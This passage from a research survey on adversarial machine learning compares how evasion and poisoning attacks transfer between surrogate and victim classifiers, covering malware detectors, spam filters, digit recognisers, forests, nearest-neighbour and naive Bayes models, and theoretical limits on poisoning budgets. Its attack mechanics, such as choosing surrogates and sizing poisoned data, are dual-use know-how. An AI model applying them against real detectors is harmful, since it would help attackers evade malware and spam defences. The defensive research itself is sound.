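| Surrogate | Weakly regularised, all surrogate data | Strongly regularised, all surrogate data | Weakly regularised, a fifth of the data | Strongly regularised, a fifth of the data |
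|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 22% | 69% | 41% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 31% | 51% | 51% | 57% |
| Ridge | 21% | 43% | 18% | 39% |
| RBF SVM | 57% | 68% | 57% | 64% |
| Neural network | 56% | 66% | 55% | 58% |

Strongly regularised surrogates did better in every row and needed little data. With about 1,180 images and no queries, an attacker could build a linear SVM and use it to alter images in ways that raised the average error to 64%.

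Copying the victim's algorithm and settings was sometimes a poor strategy. Altered images made on one weakly regularised linear SVM fooled another, trained on separate images, only 27% of the time, while images made on a strongly regularised SVM fooled the same target 80% of the time. The average gradient alignment between the two weakly regularised SVMs was 0.14, compared with 0.79 between a strongly regularised SVM and a strongly regularised neural network. A weakly regularised model's gradient seems to depend so heavily on its particular training images that it is a poor guide to any other model, even one of the same type.

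Strong regularisation made models harder to attack as well as better surrogates for attacking others. Under direct attack at a distance of 1, the linear SVM's error was 96% with weak regularisation and 19% with strong regularisation, compared with 89% and 60% for logistic regression and 17% and 10% for the RBF SVM.

Across the pairs of models, alignment correlated at 0.91 with the ratio of the transferred attack's error to the white-box attack's error. This strongly supports the formula, at least at this small budget and on this pair of digits.

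### Evasion: two linear models with little in common

The DREBIN malware data show more clearly how much the pair can matter. Demontis and colleagues trained the detectors on 30,000 apps, using 5,000 features that each record whether an app contains a particular item, such as a permission or a suspicious web address. They then altered 1,000 malicious apps, adding up to 30 features to each but removing none, so as not to break the malware. They set each detector to raise a false alarm on 0.5% of legitimate apps.

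The table shows the share of malicious apps that escaped detection after 30 additions, with all three models strongly regularised.

| Surrogate | Linear SVM as victim | Ridge as victim | Neural network as victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 12% | 8% | 11% |
| Linear SVM | 90% | 25% | 90% |
| Ridge | 19% | 99% | 22% |
| Neural network | 88% | 19% | 91% |
| White-box attack | 95% | 100% | 97% |

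Attacks transferred well between the linear SVM and the neural network but hardly at all between either of them and ridge, even though the SVM and ridge both have linear boundaries. The alignments fit this pattern: with the neural network as surrogate, alignment was 0.76 for the SVM and 0.11 for ridge. Ridge was the safest of the three against an attacker who chose the wrong surrogate, but a defender who looked only at the white-box results would conclude that it was the weakest.

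Alignment correlated less strongly with transfer on DREBIN than on the digits, with a correlation of 0.69 at five added features. On DREBIN, the strongly regularised neural network also missed more unaltered malware than the weakly regularised one, 11% against 5%.

Six years later, Djilani and colleagues found the same dependence on pairs in tests on tabular data, using mostly newer models. On the phishing data, records crafted against the network RLN cut TabTransformer's recall from 93.6% to 13.9%, close to the 8.3% that a direct attack achieved. The same records cut VIME's recall only from 92.5% to 86.6%, while a direct attack cut it to 47.1%. The two foundation models also differed, with recall falling from about 97% to 17.5% for TabICL and to 63.0% for TabPFNv2. These results agree with the theory but don't test its explanation, because Djilani and colleagues did not measure alignment.

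### Why forests break under small changes

Random forests have no gradient, so the formula cannot be applied to them. On the digits, they were the most fragile victims at small budgets. At a distance of 1, the attack images made with each of the ten surrogates raised the forests' error from 2% to between 43% and 54%. The same images raised the strongly regularised neural network's error to 14% at most.

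Demontis and colleagues found a cause in the thresholds that the trees use. One tree labelled an image as an eight if a certain pixel was above 0.002, on a scale from 0 to 1, and as a nine otherwise. The attack changed the label by raising that pixel from 0 to 0.028. The training algorithm picks thresholds based on values in the training data, so when a pixel is nearly always black in one class and bright in the other, the threshold can end up very close to black. An attack limited by straight-line distance changes almost every pixel a little, so it is likely to push at least one pixel across a threshold on every path through a tree.

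As with the decision tree in the 2016 digit study, random changes of the same size might therefore have done much of the damage. The surrogates varied widely in effectiveness against other victims, with errors on the weakly regularised linear SVM ranging from 8% to 28%, but they all did similar damage to the forests. That suggests the forests' errors depended mostly on the size and spread of the changes, and only slightly on the direction set by the surrogate. A forest would also have an error near 50% if it gave almost every altered image the same label, though an overall error rate cannot confirm that this happened.

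On DREBIN, the forests resisted the attacks well. Even after 30 additions, they missed between 2% and 15% of the malware, depending on the surrogate, compared with 5% before the attack. Demontis and colleagues attribute this to the L1 limit, because an attacker who can change only a few features is unlikely to change one that matters in every tree. But the two experiments also differ in their data. DREBIN's features are either present or absent, so no tiny change can cross a threshold, and every crossing uses one of the attacker's 30 additions. Testing both norms on the same data would show how much each difference contributes.

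Newer work on forests supports the claim about small, widespread changes. In *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma*, Alevcan, Ali and colleagues (2026) attacked a forest of 200 trees that detects Windows malware from 30 numerical features. They trained a small neural network on the forest's answers as a surrogate, and the attack could shift every feature. The forest misclassified about 12% of unaltered files. Its error rose to 18.9% when the attacker could move each feature by 0.01 standard deviations, and to 52.9% at 0.15 standard deviations.

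They also found that the single-step fast gradient sign method transferred better than a ten-step version, which reached 45.2% at most. They attribute this to the longer search fitting the quirks of the surrogate, which matches the concern about unstable loss surfaces. But the ten-step attack also moved the files about 21% less in straight-line distance, which may explain part of the gap.

Dividing the forest's error by the reported transfer score implies that the surrogate misclassified about 66% of files at every budget, but Alevcan and colleagues write that its error rose with the budget. They also altered the numerical features without building working programs from them, so the results don't show that the same changes are possible in real malware.

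*Foe for Fraud* (2025), which also used the fast gradient sign method, reports an even higher figure, a 94% transfer success rate for credit card transactions altered using logistic regression and tested on a random forest. A success rate alone can't show whether logistic regression's gradient guided the attack to the forest's weak points or whether any change of that size would have fooled it.

### Poisoning: matching the victim's regularisation

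In their poisoning experiments, Demontis and colleagues added up to 125 poisoned images to 500 training images of eights and nines, making up to 20% of the final training set poisoned. They tuned the poison on linear SVMs, RBF SVMs, logistic regression or ridge. The victims also included random forests and neural networks, for which no efficient availability attack of this kind existed at the time.

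The table shows the victims' errors with 20% poison for some of the pairs. The forest has trees of unlimited depth, and the neural network has no regularisation.

| Surrogate | Linear SVM, weak | Linear SVM, strong | RBF SVM, weak | Random forest | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No poison | 4% | 4% | 3% | 5% | 4% |
| Linear SVM, weak | 29% | 6% | 15% | 5% | 12% |
| Linear SVM, strong | 10% | 9% | 5% | 5% | 6% |
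| Logistic regression, strong | 40% | 26% | 4% | 5% | 5% |
| RBF SVM, weak | 37% | 5% | 42% | 5% | 8% |
| White-box attack | 34% | 9% | 37% | not tested | not tested |

The transferred attack beat the direct one in several cells, most strikingly for the strongly regularised linear SVM. Poison tuned on the SVM itself raised its error to 9%, while poison tuned on strongly regularised logistic regression raised it to 26%. Testing this SVM only with a white-box attack would have badly underestimated the risk. Demontis and colleagues attribute this to the smoother surrogate, which would mean that the white-box error depends on how well the attack's search works as well as on how robust the victim is.

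Strong regularisation was the best choice for every surrogate in evasion, but not in poisoning. Demontis and colleagues advise attackers to match the victim's level of regularisation, because this tends to align the gradients. At 5% poison on the digits, a surrogate with matching regularisation caused the highest error, or tied for it, for all eight SVM, logistic and ridge victims. At 20%, the advice failed for the weakly regularised linear victims, which had the highest error when the surrogate was strongly regularised logistic regression or ridge. The stability of the surrogate's loss mattered less than in evasion, and SVM surrogates with more variable losses even transferred better.

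The forests' error never rose above 6% on the digits, and the neural networks also did well against most surrogates. Demontis and colleagues think that high-capacity models can fit the odd poisoned images separately, without changing how they treat the rest. The forest result shows only that forests resist poisoning attacks designed for other learners, because they knew of no attack designed for forests to use as a comparison.

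The resistance was also weaker on a second data set. They trained classifiers to recognise the most photographed person among six public figures, with 300 photographs each for training, validation and testing. At 20% poison, the forests' error rates rose from 21% and 22% to as much as 30% and 31%, and those of the two simple neural networks rose from 16% and 17% to as much as 33% and 34%.

The theory explains these poisoning results much less well than the evasion results. The correlation between alignment and the ratio of transferred to white-box error was 0.31 both on the digits at 10% poison and on the faces at 20%. That accounts for about a tenth of the variation between pairs, while the correlation of 0.91 for evasion on the digits accounts for more than four fifths. Demontis and colleagues present alignment as a common explanation for both kinds of attack, and the link is statistically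 significant in both. But an attacker or defender who used alignment to predict which poison would transfer would often be wrong.

### Where the formula stops working

The straight-line approximation fails when the victim's loss curves sharply. Suppose that changing the features of the victim with gradient (4, −3) from the worked example by a and b raises its loss by 4a − 3b + 10ab. The curved term, 10ab, doesn't affect the gradient at the starting point, so the formula still gives a rise of 0 after transfer and 2.5 under a direct attack. But the transferred change of (0.3, 0.4) raises the loss by 1.2, almost as much as the direct attack, which follows the victim's gradient with a change of (0.4, −0.3) and raises the loss by 1.3.

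The derivation also leaves out limits on individual features. A pixel can't be darker than black, and the DREBIN attacker could only add features, so the change the derivation identifies as best may not be possible. A rise in loss also doesn't always produce a mistake, because if the victim was very confident in the right answer, its loss can rise a lot before its prediction changes.

Gradient size can't be used to rank different learning algorithms by vulnerability. On the digits, the weakly regularised logistic regression had the largest gradients, yet ridge and the linear SVM with weak regularisation were easier to attack. This is partly because each algorithm has its own scale. Doubling all the weights of a linear classifier, including its constant term, doubles its gradient but leaves every prediction the same. Demontis and colleagues therefore compare gradient size and the variance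 of the loss only between models trained with the same algorithm. Alignment doesn't depend on scale, but calculating it requires the victim's gradient, which an outsider doesn't have.

Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, directly attacked kernel SVMs and related models, mostly on image data. Even within this family, kernels that produce smoother functions gave less robust models. The regularisation penalty made little difference to robustness until it was very large, and then it reduced accuracy on clean data. They didn't test transfer, and the smoothness of a kernel is a different setting from the penalty that Demontis and colleagues varied for their SVMs. Still, the results count against the general advice that a defender should pick the simplest, smoothest model that performs well enough.

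### What later theory and tests add

Later theorists have mostly kept the same factors and tried to turn the approximation into a guarantee. *TRS* (2021) proves that an attack transfers with probability at least C − k · √(1 − S), where S is the similarity of the two models' loss gradients. C and k depend on how smooth the models are and how often they err on clean data, among other things. The square root rises from 0.2 when S is 0.96 to 1 when S is 0, so the guarantee weakens as the gradients diverge. It also weakens when the models are less smooth, because C falls and k rises, so it guarantees little for two models with jagged loss surfaces even if their gradients are similar.

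*Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) uses a similar bound to study the attacker's choice of surrogate and also finds that smoother surrogates and more similar gradients raise the guaranteed transfer. *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Model Alignment* (2023) found that training a surrogate to agree more closely with another model also flattened its loss surface, so smoothness and similarity can be hard to separate in practice. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) bounds the gap between an attack's performance on a collection of surrogates and its performance on the intended victims. One term in the bound measures how much the two groups of models differ under attack, and another is proportional to a parameter that defines which altered inputs the theorem covers.

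Attempts to predict transfer from simple properties of the models have had mixed results. *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compared similarity scores for neural networks with the success of attacks between them. For two groups of attacks, a decision tree could predict success from the scores, but it was not as accurate for a broader group, and the paper found no clear trend.

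*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) ranked 68 defended image classifiers by how well they resisted a white-box attack and used models from each tenth of the ranking as surrogates. Across nine attack methods, the correlation between a surrogate's robustness and its success as a surrogate ranged from −0.5 to 0.5. In the digit experiments, by contrast, the more robust version of each algorithm was always the better surrogate. Because all 68 models had defences, they may have been too similar to show this pattern.

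High transfer rates can also come from a lenient test. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) repeated transfer attacks on image models under stricter rules, meant to keep heavy image distortion from inflating the results. Transfer success fell substantially, even where white-box success stayed high. The same problem arises with the forests, where a large enough change may do damage regardless of which surrogate produced it.

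*Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers* (2026) is the most direct recent challenge to the importance of the surrogate. It compares XGBoost, a neural network and logistic regression as surrogates for attacking language models that classify network traffic, in eight combinations of victim and data set. Attacks built with logistic regression fooled the victims 50.5% of the time on average, and those built with XGBoost 50.1%, although one is a simple linear model and the other an ensemble of trees. Success varied more between combinations than between surrogates. The three surrogates' success rates ranged from 28.7% to 39.6% on the UNSW-NB15 data set and from 47.8% to 56.6% on HIKARI-2021. Because the victim changed along with the data set, it is unclear which of the two caused the difference.

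## The view that the data set the price more than the learner does

Several researchers argue that the data matter more than the choice of learner. In their view, the task itself limits how much effort an attack can require, so a defender gains limited protection by switching learning algorithms. If they are right, a task that is easy to attack through one learner is probably easy to attack through others. Most of the evidence concerns poisoning by an attacker who knows the victim model, so it does not test whether an attack built for one learner works on another.

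### The same budget on seven data sets

*What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (Suya, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested four published availability attacks on undefended linear SVMs and logistic regression models. The attacker knew everything about the models and could add poisoned records equal to 3% of the training set. The paper reported the most damaging attack for each data set.

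Six of the seven data sets were three pairs of MNIST digits, photographs of dogs and fish (Dogfish), census records (Adult), and spam and legitimate emails (Enron). The seventh was Enron without the 3% of emails closest to the SVM's boundary. The next part explains the ratios in the last two columns of the table.

| Data set | SVM error before attack | Rise, SVM | Rise, logistic regression | Separation ÷ spread (SVM) | Separation ÷ permitted range (SVM) |
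|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 1 and 7 | 1.2% | 2.4 points | 1.8 points | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| Digits 6 and 9 | 0.3% | 2.7 points | 2.3 points | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Adult | 21.5% | 3.2 points | 2.5 points | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| Digits 4 and 9 | 4.3% | 6.6 points | 5.8 points | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogfish | 0.8% | 7.9 points | 6.8 points | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron | 2.9% | 31.9 points | 33.1 points | 1.18 | 0.01 |
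| Enron, filtered | 0.2% | 33.1 points | 33.0 points | 1.18 | 0.01 |

Switching between the SVM and logistic regression changed the damage by at most 1.2 percentage points on any data set, while switching data sets changed it by as much as 31. The error before the attack did not predict the damage well. The attack did little damage on Adult, which had by far the highest initial error, and the most on filtered Enron, which had the lowest.

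This is the most direct evidence for the view, but it compares only two learners, both with flat decision boundaries. It can't show how much a random forest or a nearest-neighbour classifier would have lost on the same emails.

### Separation, spread and room for poison

Suya and colleagues trace the differences to three properties of the task. They measure these properties by training a linear classifier on clean data and using it to score every record, leaving out the constant term.

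- Separation is the distance between the average positions of the two classes on this line.
- Spread is the standard deviation of the positions within a class.
- The permitted range is the length of the stretch of line that poisoned records could occupy.

If the class averages are −3 and 3, the spread is 1, and poison points can lie anywhere from −15 to 15, the separation is 6 times the spread and 0.2 times the permitted range.

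When the classes are compact and far apart, few records lie near the boundary, so the attacker has to move the boundary a long way to cause many errors. This is easier when the permitted range of feature values is wide, because the SVM's loss on a misclassified record keeps growing with the record's distance from the boundary, and a single distant mislabelled record can outweigh many ordinary ones.

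Suya and colleagues worked out the best possible attack for a simplified case with one feature, two equally common classes that follow bell curves of the same width, and a classifier whose weight can only be 1 or −1. This attack puts all the poison at the ends of the permitted range, with the wrong labels. If the budget and the range are large enough, it flips the sign of the weight. When the class averages are four standard deviations apart, this raises the error from 2.3% to 97.7%. If the budget or the range is too small, the attacker can only shift the boundary, which does less damage when the classes are farther apart relative to their spread.

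For other distributions, they proved an upper limit for linear classifiers:

Error after poisoning ≤ clean loss + ε · ℓ(permitted range)

Here ε is the budget as a share of the clean training set, and ℓ is the learner's loss on a record that far on the wrong side of the decision boundary. For an SVM, ignoring the regularisation penalty, ℓ is 1 plus the range. With a clean loss of 0.05 and a budget of 3%, the error is at most 14% for a range of 2 and at most 38% for a range of 10.

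In practice, attacks fall well short of the limit. A tighter, approximate version put the worst possible error at 20.1% for the digits 1 and 7 and 34.9% for Dogfish, but the best attacks reached only 3.6% and 8.7%. The digits may therefore be less robust than they look. Some attacks did less damage to Enron with a larger budget, which shows they were not optimal.

Suya and colleagues also changed the task directly. When they let the attacker use pixels up to ten times as bright as white, the damage on the digits 1 and 7 rose from 2.4 to 15.6 points, although the clean data and the SVM stayed the same. When they instead replaced images far from the boundary with copies of images close to it, the damage rose from 2.4 to as much as 8.1 points. These tests suggest that the properties cause the differences in damage, but they cover only one pair of digits, and the second test changed both ratios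 at once.

### How much poison a task can absorb

Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, proposed a limit that applies to nearly any learner and any task. They conjectured that if a task takes at least n clean records to learn, no defence can tolerate more than on the order of N/n poisoned records in a training set of size N.

The exact claim concerns a single input x and its most likely label y. Let n be the smallest number of clean records from which some learner predicts y with at least a fixed probability τ. Then, for any learner trained on N records, an attacker can reduce the probability of predicting y to that of a random guess or lower by changing at most on the order of N/n records on average. The attacker knows the distribution of the clean data and can insert and remove records. A flipped label counts as two changes, as it does under Mei and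 Zhu's rule.

With 50,000 training records and n equal to 500, N/n is 100, or 0.2% of the data. But the limit is only of order N/n, and nobody knows the constant for real tasks, so the actual limit could be 10 records or 1,000.

If 100 of the 50,000 records are poisoned, a random sample of 500 contains one of them on average, so a learner that needs 500 records has no guarantee of a clean sample. A defender can get close to the limit with Deep Partition Aggregation, a published defence that splits the records into groups, trains a model on each and takes a vote. With 100 groups of 500, each inserted or removed record affects only one model, so the attacker needs to alter many groups to overturn a clear majority.

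The conjecture can't cover every learner, because poisoned data can't affect a program that has the right answer built in and needs no training data. Wang and colleagues therefore consider only "plausible" learners, which depend on the data in a sensible way. In one of their cases, swapping the labels "cat" and "dog" throughout the training set must also swap the learner's predictions.

They present proofs for three artificial tasks.

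- In the easiest, the learner already knows which records belong together and only has to find out the name of each of k classes. It needs the order of k records, and an attacker who changes the order of 1/k of the training set defeats it.
- In the hardest, the labels of m possible inputs have nothing to do with one another, so the learner can only memorise them. The order of m records is necessary, and poisoning the order of 1/m of the set is enough.
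- In the last, each of k classes forms a round, bell-shaped cloud. The learner needs at least the order of k/Δ records, and the attacker has to change the order of Δ/k of the set. Δ is close to 0 when x is almost equally far from the two nearest class centres, and it approaches 1 as the difference grows.

For real images, emails or medical records, the claim remains a conjecture. Wang and colleagues support it with a more general argument about two possible data distributions under which x should get different labels. Let δ be the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event. A learner needs at least on the order of 1/δ records to tell the distributions apart, and an attacker can make data from one look exactly like data from the other by changing an average fraction δ of the records.

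This matches N/n only if on the order of 1/δ records are also enough for the learner, which may not be true when labels are noisy. Suppose that 51% of the records for some input have label A and 49% have label B. A learner needs about 2,500 of them to pick the majority label 84% of the time, so N/n is 0.04% of the records. But in a large data set the attacker has to flip about 1% of the labels to produce a tie, so the conjecture overstates the attacker's power in this case. The proof for bell-shaped classes has the same gap, because it gives only a minimum for n.

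### A budget that works against any deterministic learner

Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, proved a theorem about poisoning with an explicit limit on how many records the attacker replaces. The theorem assumes that the learner is deterministic, meaning that the same training set always produces the same model, and that its m training records are independent draws from one distribution. The attacker sees the whole training set and replaces some records with others that also have correct labels.

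Choose any input, and let p be the probability that the learner gets it wrong without an attack because of an unlucky draw of training data. For any γ between 0 and 1, an attacker can raise this probability to at least 1 − γ by replacing no more than b records, where

b = √(m · ln(1 / (p · γ)))

The same formula applies to an availability attack if p is the probability that the model's overall error exceeds some threshold without an attack.

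With 50,000 records and both p and γ at 1%, the budget b is 679 records, or about 1.4% of the training set. Reducing p to one in a million raises b only to 960. With five million records and p back at 1%, b is 6,786, or 0.14% of the set. The budget grows with the square root of the training set's size, so the share the attacker needs to replace shrinks as the set grows.

The proof relies on concentration of measure, a property of large random samples. In 50,000 tosses of a fair coin, the number of heads has a standard deviation of only 112, so changing a few hundred tosses is nearly always enough to make heads and tails equal. Training sets behave similarly. Call a training set bad if the learner gets the chosen input wrong after training on it. Bad sets have probability p, and an inequality proved by the mathematician Michel Talagrand shows that the probability of drawing a set more than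 b replacements away from every bad one is at most e^(−b²/m) / p. Setting this bound equal to γ gives the formula for b. The attacker then replaces the records that turn the actual training set into a nearby bad one.

The type of learner affects the budget only through p, so this theorem is the strongest support for the view that the choice of algorithm matters little. But p can make a large difference, because a good learner's chance of failing on an easy input may fall exponentially as the training set grows. If p is e^(−m/1000), the attacker's budget is a little over 3% of the records whether the training set has 50,000 or five million, so a larger training set no longer reduces the share. Consistent with this, *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning* (2021) found that learning remains possible when the attacker's budget grows more slowly than the training set. A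 budget that grows in proportion to the training set can push the expected error on the target up to 100%.

The theorem also assumes an attacker with complete knowledge and unlimited computing power, and the budget is an upper limit on how much data that attacker would need to replace. Few outsiders can see all the data before choosing what to replace, and finding the nearest bad training set could require trying an enormous number of combinations.

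Mahloujifar and colleagues used concentration to derive limits for evasion too. If an input has d independent features, a classifier with some fixed error rate can be wrong on almost every input after an attacker changes on the order of √d features. They left open whether real images are concentrated enough for such limits to matter. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) later gave evasion attacks of this kind that are practical in the theorist's sense of running in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size.

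*Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) then estimated the concentration of MNIST and of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In most settings, the best defended models made far more errors under attack than concentration alone would make unavoidable. Either better learners are possible or some other property of the data limits them, and the measurements can't show which.

### What the learner can still change

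The number n in the conjecture is defined for the most data-efficient learner possible, but a defender has to use a learner that exists. Wang and colleagues made their models more data-efficient by training them on randomly altered copies of the images. This technique, called data augmentation, assumes that a slightly changed photograph still shows the same object. The models reached about the same accuracy with half as much data on CIFAR-10, and with a quarter to a third as much on a set of traffic signs. The number of poisoned records that the voting defence could provably tolerate roughly doubled on CIFAR-10 and more than tripled on the traffic signs. The improvement came from the learner's assumptions, since the original images were the same.

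Suya and colleagues found something similar when they trained linear classifiers to tell trucks from ships using features taken from neural networks. Features from deeper networks that were trained longer separated the classes better, and the same amount of poisoning did less damage. The correlation between damage and each of the two ratios was −0.98. How well the classes separate therefore depends partly on which features the defender chooses.

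The ratios can also change with the learner on the same data. Adult's separation divided by spread was 9.65 with the SVM but 4.62 with logistic regression, which is below Dogfish's 5.03 even though the attacks did less damage on Adult. The ratios failed to rank data sets correctly across different neural networks. Based on the ratios, CIFAR-10 with a deep network, ResNet-18, should have been more robust than MNIST with a simple convolutional network, but attacks with 3% poison raised the error by 13.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 9.6 on MNIST.

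Suya and colleagues reply that the conjecture is too pessimistic about availability attacks that only add records. A different handful of poisoned records might be enough to change each prediction, but an availability attack has to change many predictions with one poisoned training set. In one of the conjecture paper's CIFAR-10 experiments, the voting defence could no longer guarantee any correct prediction at 0.5% poison. Yet the best attack Suya and colleagues knew of, with 3% poison, lowered an ordinary network's accuracy only from 95% to 81%. They also point out that n doesn't reflect the range of values the poison may take. Allowing brighter pixels in the poison left the clean digits, and therefore n, unchanged, but increased the damage more than sixfold.

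In later theory, the task plays a large role, but the learner still matters. Hanneke and colleagues (2022), in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*, studied tasks that some rule in a known class solves perfectly. They proved that the lowest achievable error under a targeted attack is of the order of the poisoned share times the class's VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that its rules can label in every possible way. Flat boundaries over 100 features have a VC dimension of 101, so poisoning 0.01% of the records allows an error of the order of 1%. The best learners in the proof combine rules into predictors outside the original class. A learner that must output a flat boundary can also keep its error proportional to the poisoned share, but the known guarantee may depend more heavily on the VC dimension.

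When no rule in the class is perfect, it matters whether the learner is randomised. Hanneke and colleagues showed that an attacker can force any deterministic learner to at least twice the error of the best rule. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (2025) proved that randomised learners can keep the extra error to the order of the square root of the product of the VC dimension and the poisoned share. In the example with 100 features, that is about 10 percentage points if the unknown constant is 1.

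The type of learner can matter even more in availability attacks. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) considers learners that choose the rule with the fewest mistakes on the training set. An attacker may be able to push such a learner's error to 10% by flipping slightly more than 5% of the labels, because a bare majority of false labels in a region changes the answer there. A learner that stored a separate majority label for each region would do little worse than this. If the clean labels in each region all agreed, adding 3% poisoned records could raise its error by about 3 points. On Enron, the same proportion raised the linear SVM's error by 32 points, because extreme records can move its whole boundary. But separate majority labels work only if each region contains enough records, and emails vary too much for that unless the learner starts with information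 about which ones are alike.

Attacks can vary in difficulty even when the data set and learner are fixed. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) reports 900 targeted attacks, one for each of the nine wrong labels on each of 100 CIFAR-10 photographs of planes, with a poisoning budget of 1%. Over eight trials per attack, about 59% of the attacks succeeded every time, while 17% succeeded in fewer than 40% of trials. The average success rate of 79% is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is to change the prediction for a particular plane.

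## What it costs to attack neighbours, trees, naive Bayes and neural networks

Most of the poisoning figures given so far come from linear classifiers, where one extreme record can move the whole decision boundary. In other types of classifier, false records affect predictions in different ways, which largely determine how many records an attacker needs. These differences also affect how much we can conclude from a published test. Many papers flip labels at random, which measures how well a learner copes with noise, but an attacker who chooses the labels carefully may need to flip far fewer.

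### Nearest neighbours

Suppose a classifier predicts by majority vote among the five stored records nearest the input, and four of the five have the right label. An attacker can change the prediction by flipping two of the correct labels, which turns a 4–1 vote into 2–3. If all five labels are correct, the attacker must flip three. The attacker can also add false records close to the input, each of which pushes out the farthest of the five. Against a 4–1 vote, two false records are enough if both push out correct ones, but a third is needed if one of them displaces the record that was already wrong. These numbers don't depend on the size of the training set.

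The number of label flips needed to lower overall accuracy does grow with the training set. With 10,000 records and five votes per input, each record votes on an average of 0.05% of inputs, so one flip changes 0.0005 votes per input. Reversing a prediction with a 4–1 vote takes two changed votes, so reversing 10% of all predictions by that margin takes 0.2 changed votes per input on average. The attacker therefore needs at least 400 flips, or 4% of the labels, even if every changed vote helps reverse a prediction. If the votes are unanimous, the minimum is 600. With a million records, the figures are 40,000 and 60,000. The estimate assumes that all records vote equally often, so an attacker who finds records that lie close to many inputs could need fewer flips.

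Most randomly flipped labels do not change a nearest-neighbour classifier's predictions, because correct labels nearby outvote them. If each label has an independent 10% chance of being flipped, a vote of five neighbours that would have been unanimous is reversed for only 0.9% of inputs. Flips do more damage when the attacker concentrates them. Vasu, Seetharaman and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Data Subversion Attack Against Binary Classifiers*, tuned flips to a nearest-neighbour classifier trained on 200 artificial records arranged in a circular pattern. Its error on 800 separate records rose from 5.4% to 15.0% with 10% of labels flipped, to 27.0% with 20% and to 39.9% with 30%. Each 1% of labels flipped therefore added about one percentage point of error. With 10% flipped, the increase was roughly eleven times what the calculation gives for random flips.

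Using more neighbours helps against random label flips. Paracha, Arshad and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Behavioral Analysis of Machine Learning Algorithms Against Data Poisoning*, tested this on four data sets for detecting botnets and network intrusions. Flipping 25% of the labels in the BotDroid data cut accuracy from 97.5% to 69.3% with three neighbours, but only from 96.7% to 88.7% with fifteen. On all four data sets, accuracy fell about a third as much with fifteen neighbours as with three.

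Those losses are larger than independent flips should cause. With 25% of labels flipped independently, a unanimous vote would be reversed 15.6% of the time with three neighbours and 1.7% with fifteen, but accuracy on BotDroid fell by 28 and 8 points respectively. Either many votes were already close, or the false labels were not spread evenly. A larger k also makes a single prediction harder to change, since reversing a unanimous vote takes two flips with three neighbours and eight with fifteen.

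### Naive Bayes

In naive Bayes, one added record changes the count of every feature it contains, and those counts affect every prediction that uses the features. The rare word in the earlier SpamBayes example occurs in 5 of 5,000 spam emails and 45 of 5,000 legitimate ones, so it is nine times as frequent in legitimate mail. If a message contains ten such words and the filter uses only the words present, naive Bayes multiplies the ratios and gets odds of about 3.5 billion to 1 that the message is legitimate.

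If an attacker adds 41 emails that contain all ten words and are labelled as spam, each word's count in spam rises to 46 of 5,041. That is slightly more frequent than 45 of 5,000, so all ten words count as evidence of spam and the message is blocked. The added emails increase the training set by 0.4%. With 101 emails, the number Nelson and colleagues used in their dictionary attack on SpamBayes, the odds would be about 4,300 to 1 in favour of spam. SpamBayes combines word scores with a different formula, so these figures illustrate the mechanism but don't reproduce that experiment.

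The same 41 emails would be enough to block a message of a hundred such words, because each email can contain all of them. If the emails contain a whole dictionary, they also block other legitimate messages made up of equally rare words. Lowering overall accuracy therefore takes little more effort than changing one prediction, unlike in the nearest-neighbour case. Common words require more emails. For a word that appears in 50 of the spam emails and 450 of the legitimate ones, the attacker needs 440.

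Random label flips hardly exploit this weakness. If the attacker flips 20% of the labels in both classes, a fifth of each class now comes from the other, so the rare word's frequency rises on average from 0.1% to 0.26% in spam and falls from 0.9% to 0.74% in legitimate mail. The word is still more common in legitimate mail, and the odds that the ten-word message is legitimate are still about 35,000 to 1. When the classes are equally common, the attacker has to flip more than half of all labels at random before the word becomes, on average, more common in spam. A test with random flips could therefore make naive Bayes look almost immune, although 41 well-chosen emails can make it misclassify the same message.

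### Trees and forests

*Timber! Poisoning Decision Trees* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and Vettori, 2024) describes trees in which each split is chosen by its information gain, the drop in entropy after the split. For two classes, entropy is 0 when every record in a group has the same label and 1 when the labels are evenly mixed.

Suppose a group contains ten positive and ten negative records, and the tree can choose between two splits.

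| | Left group | Right group | Gain before the flip | Gain after the flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split A | 8 positive, 2 negative | 2 positive, 8 negative | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| Split B | 7 positive, 2 negative | 3 positive, 8 negative | 0.19 | 0.27 |

The tree chooses split A over split B. The attacker then relabels as negative one positive record that falls on the left under A and on the right under B. This makes A's groups less pure and B's purer, so the tree switches to B, and the learner must refit everything below the split to different groups of records.

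Timber, an attack on decision trees by Calzavara and colleagues, tries flipping each training label in turn, keeps the flip that lowers accuracy most, and repeats until it reaches its limit on flips. If it retrained the whole tree for each trial, an attack with 500 flips on 5,000 records could train up to 2.5 million trees. But one flip seldom changes a split near the top of a large tree, because thousands of other labels also affect the choice of split. Timber therefore marks in advance which labels cannot affect each split, and retrains only the part of the tree that a flip can change. On Musk2, a data set for classifying molecules, Timber took 1 hour and 41 minutes, while the search that retrained the whole tree each time had not finished after ten hours.

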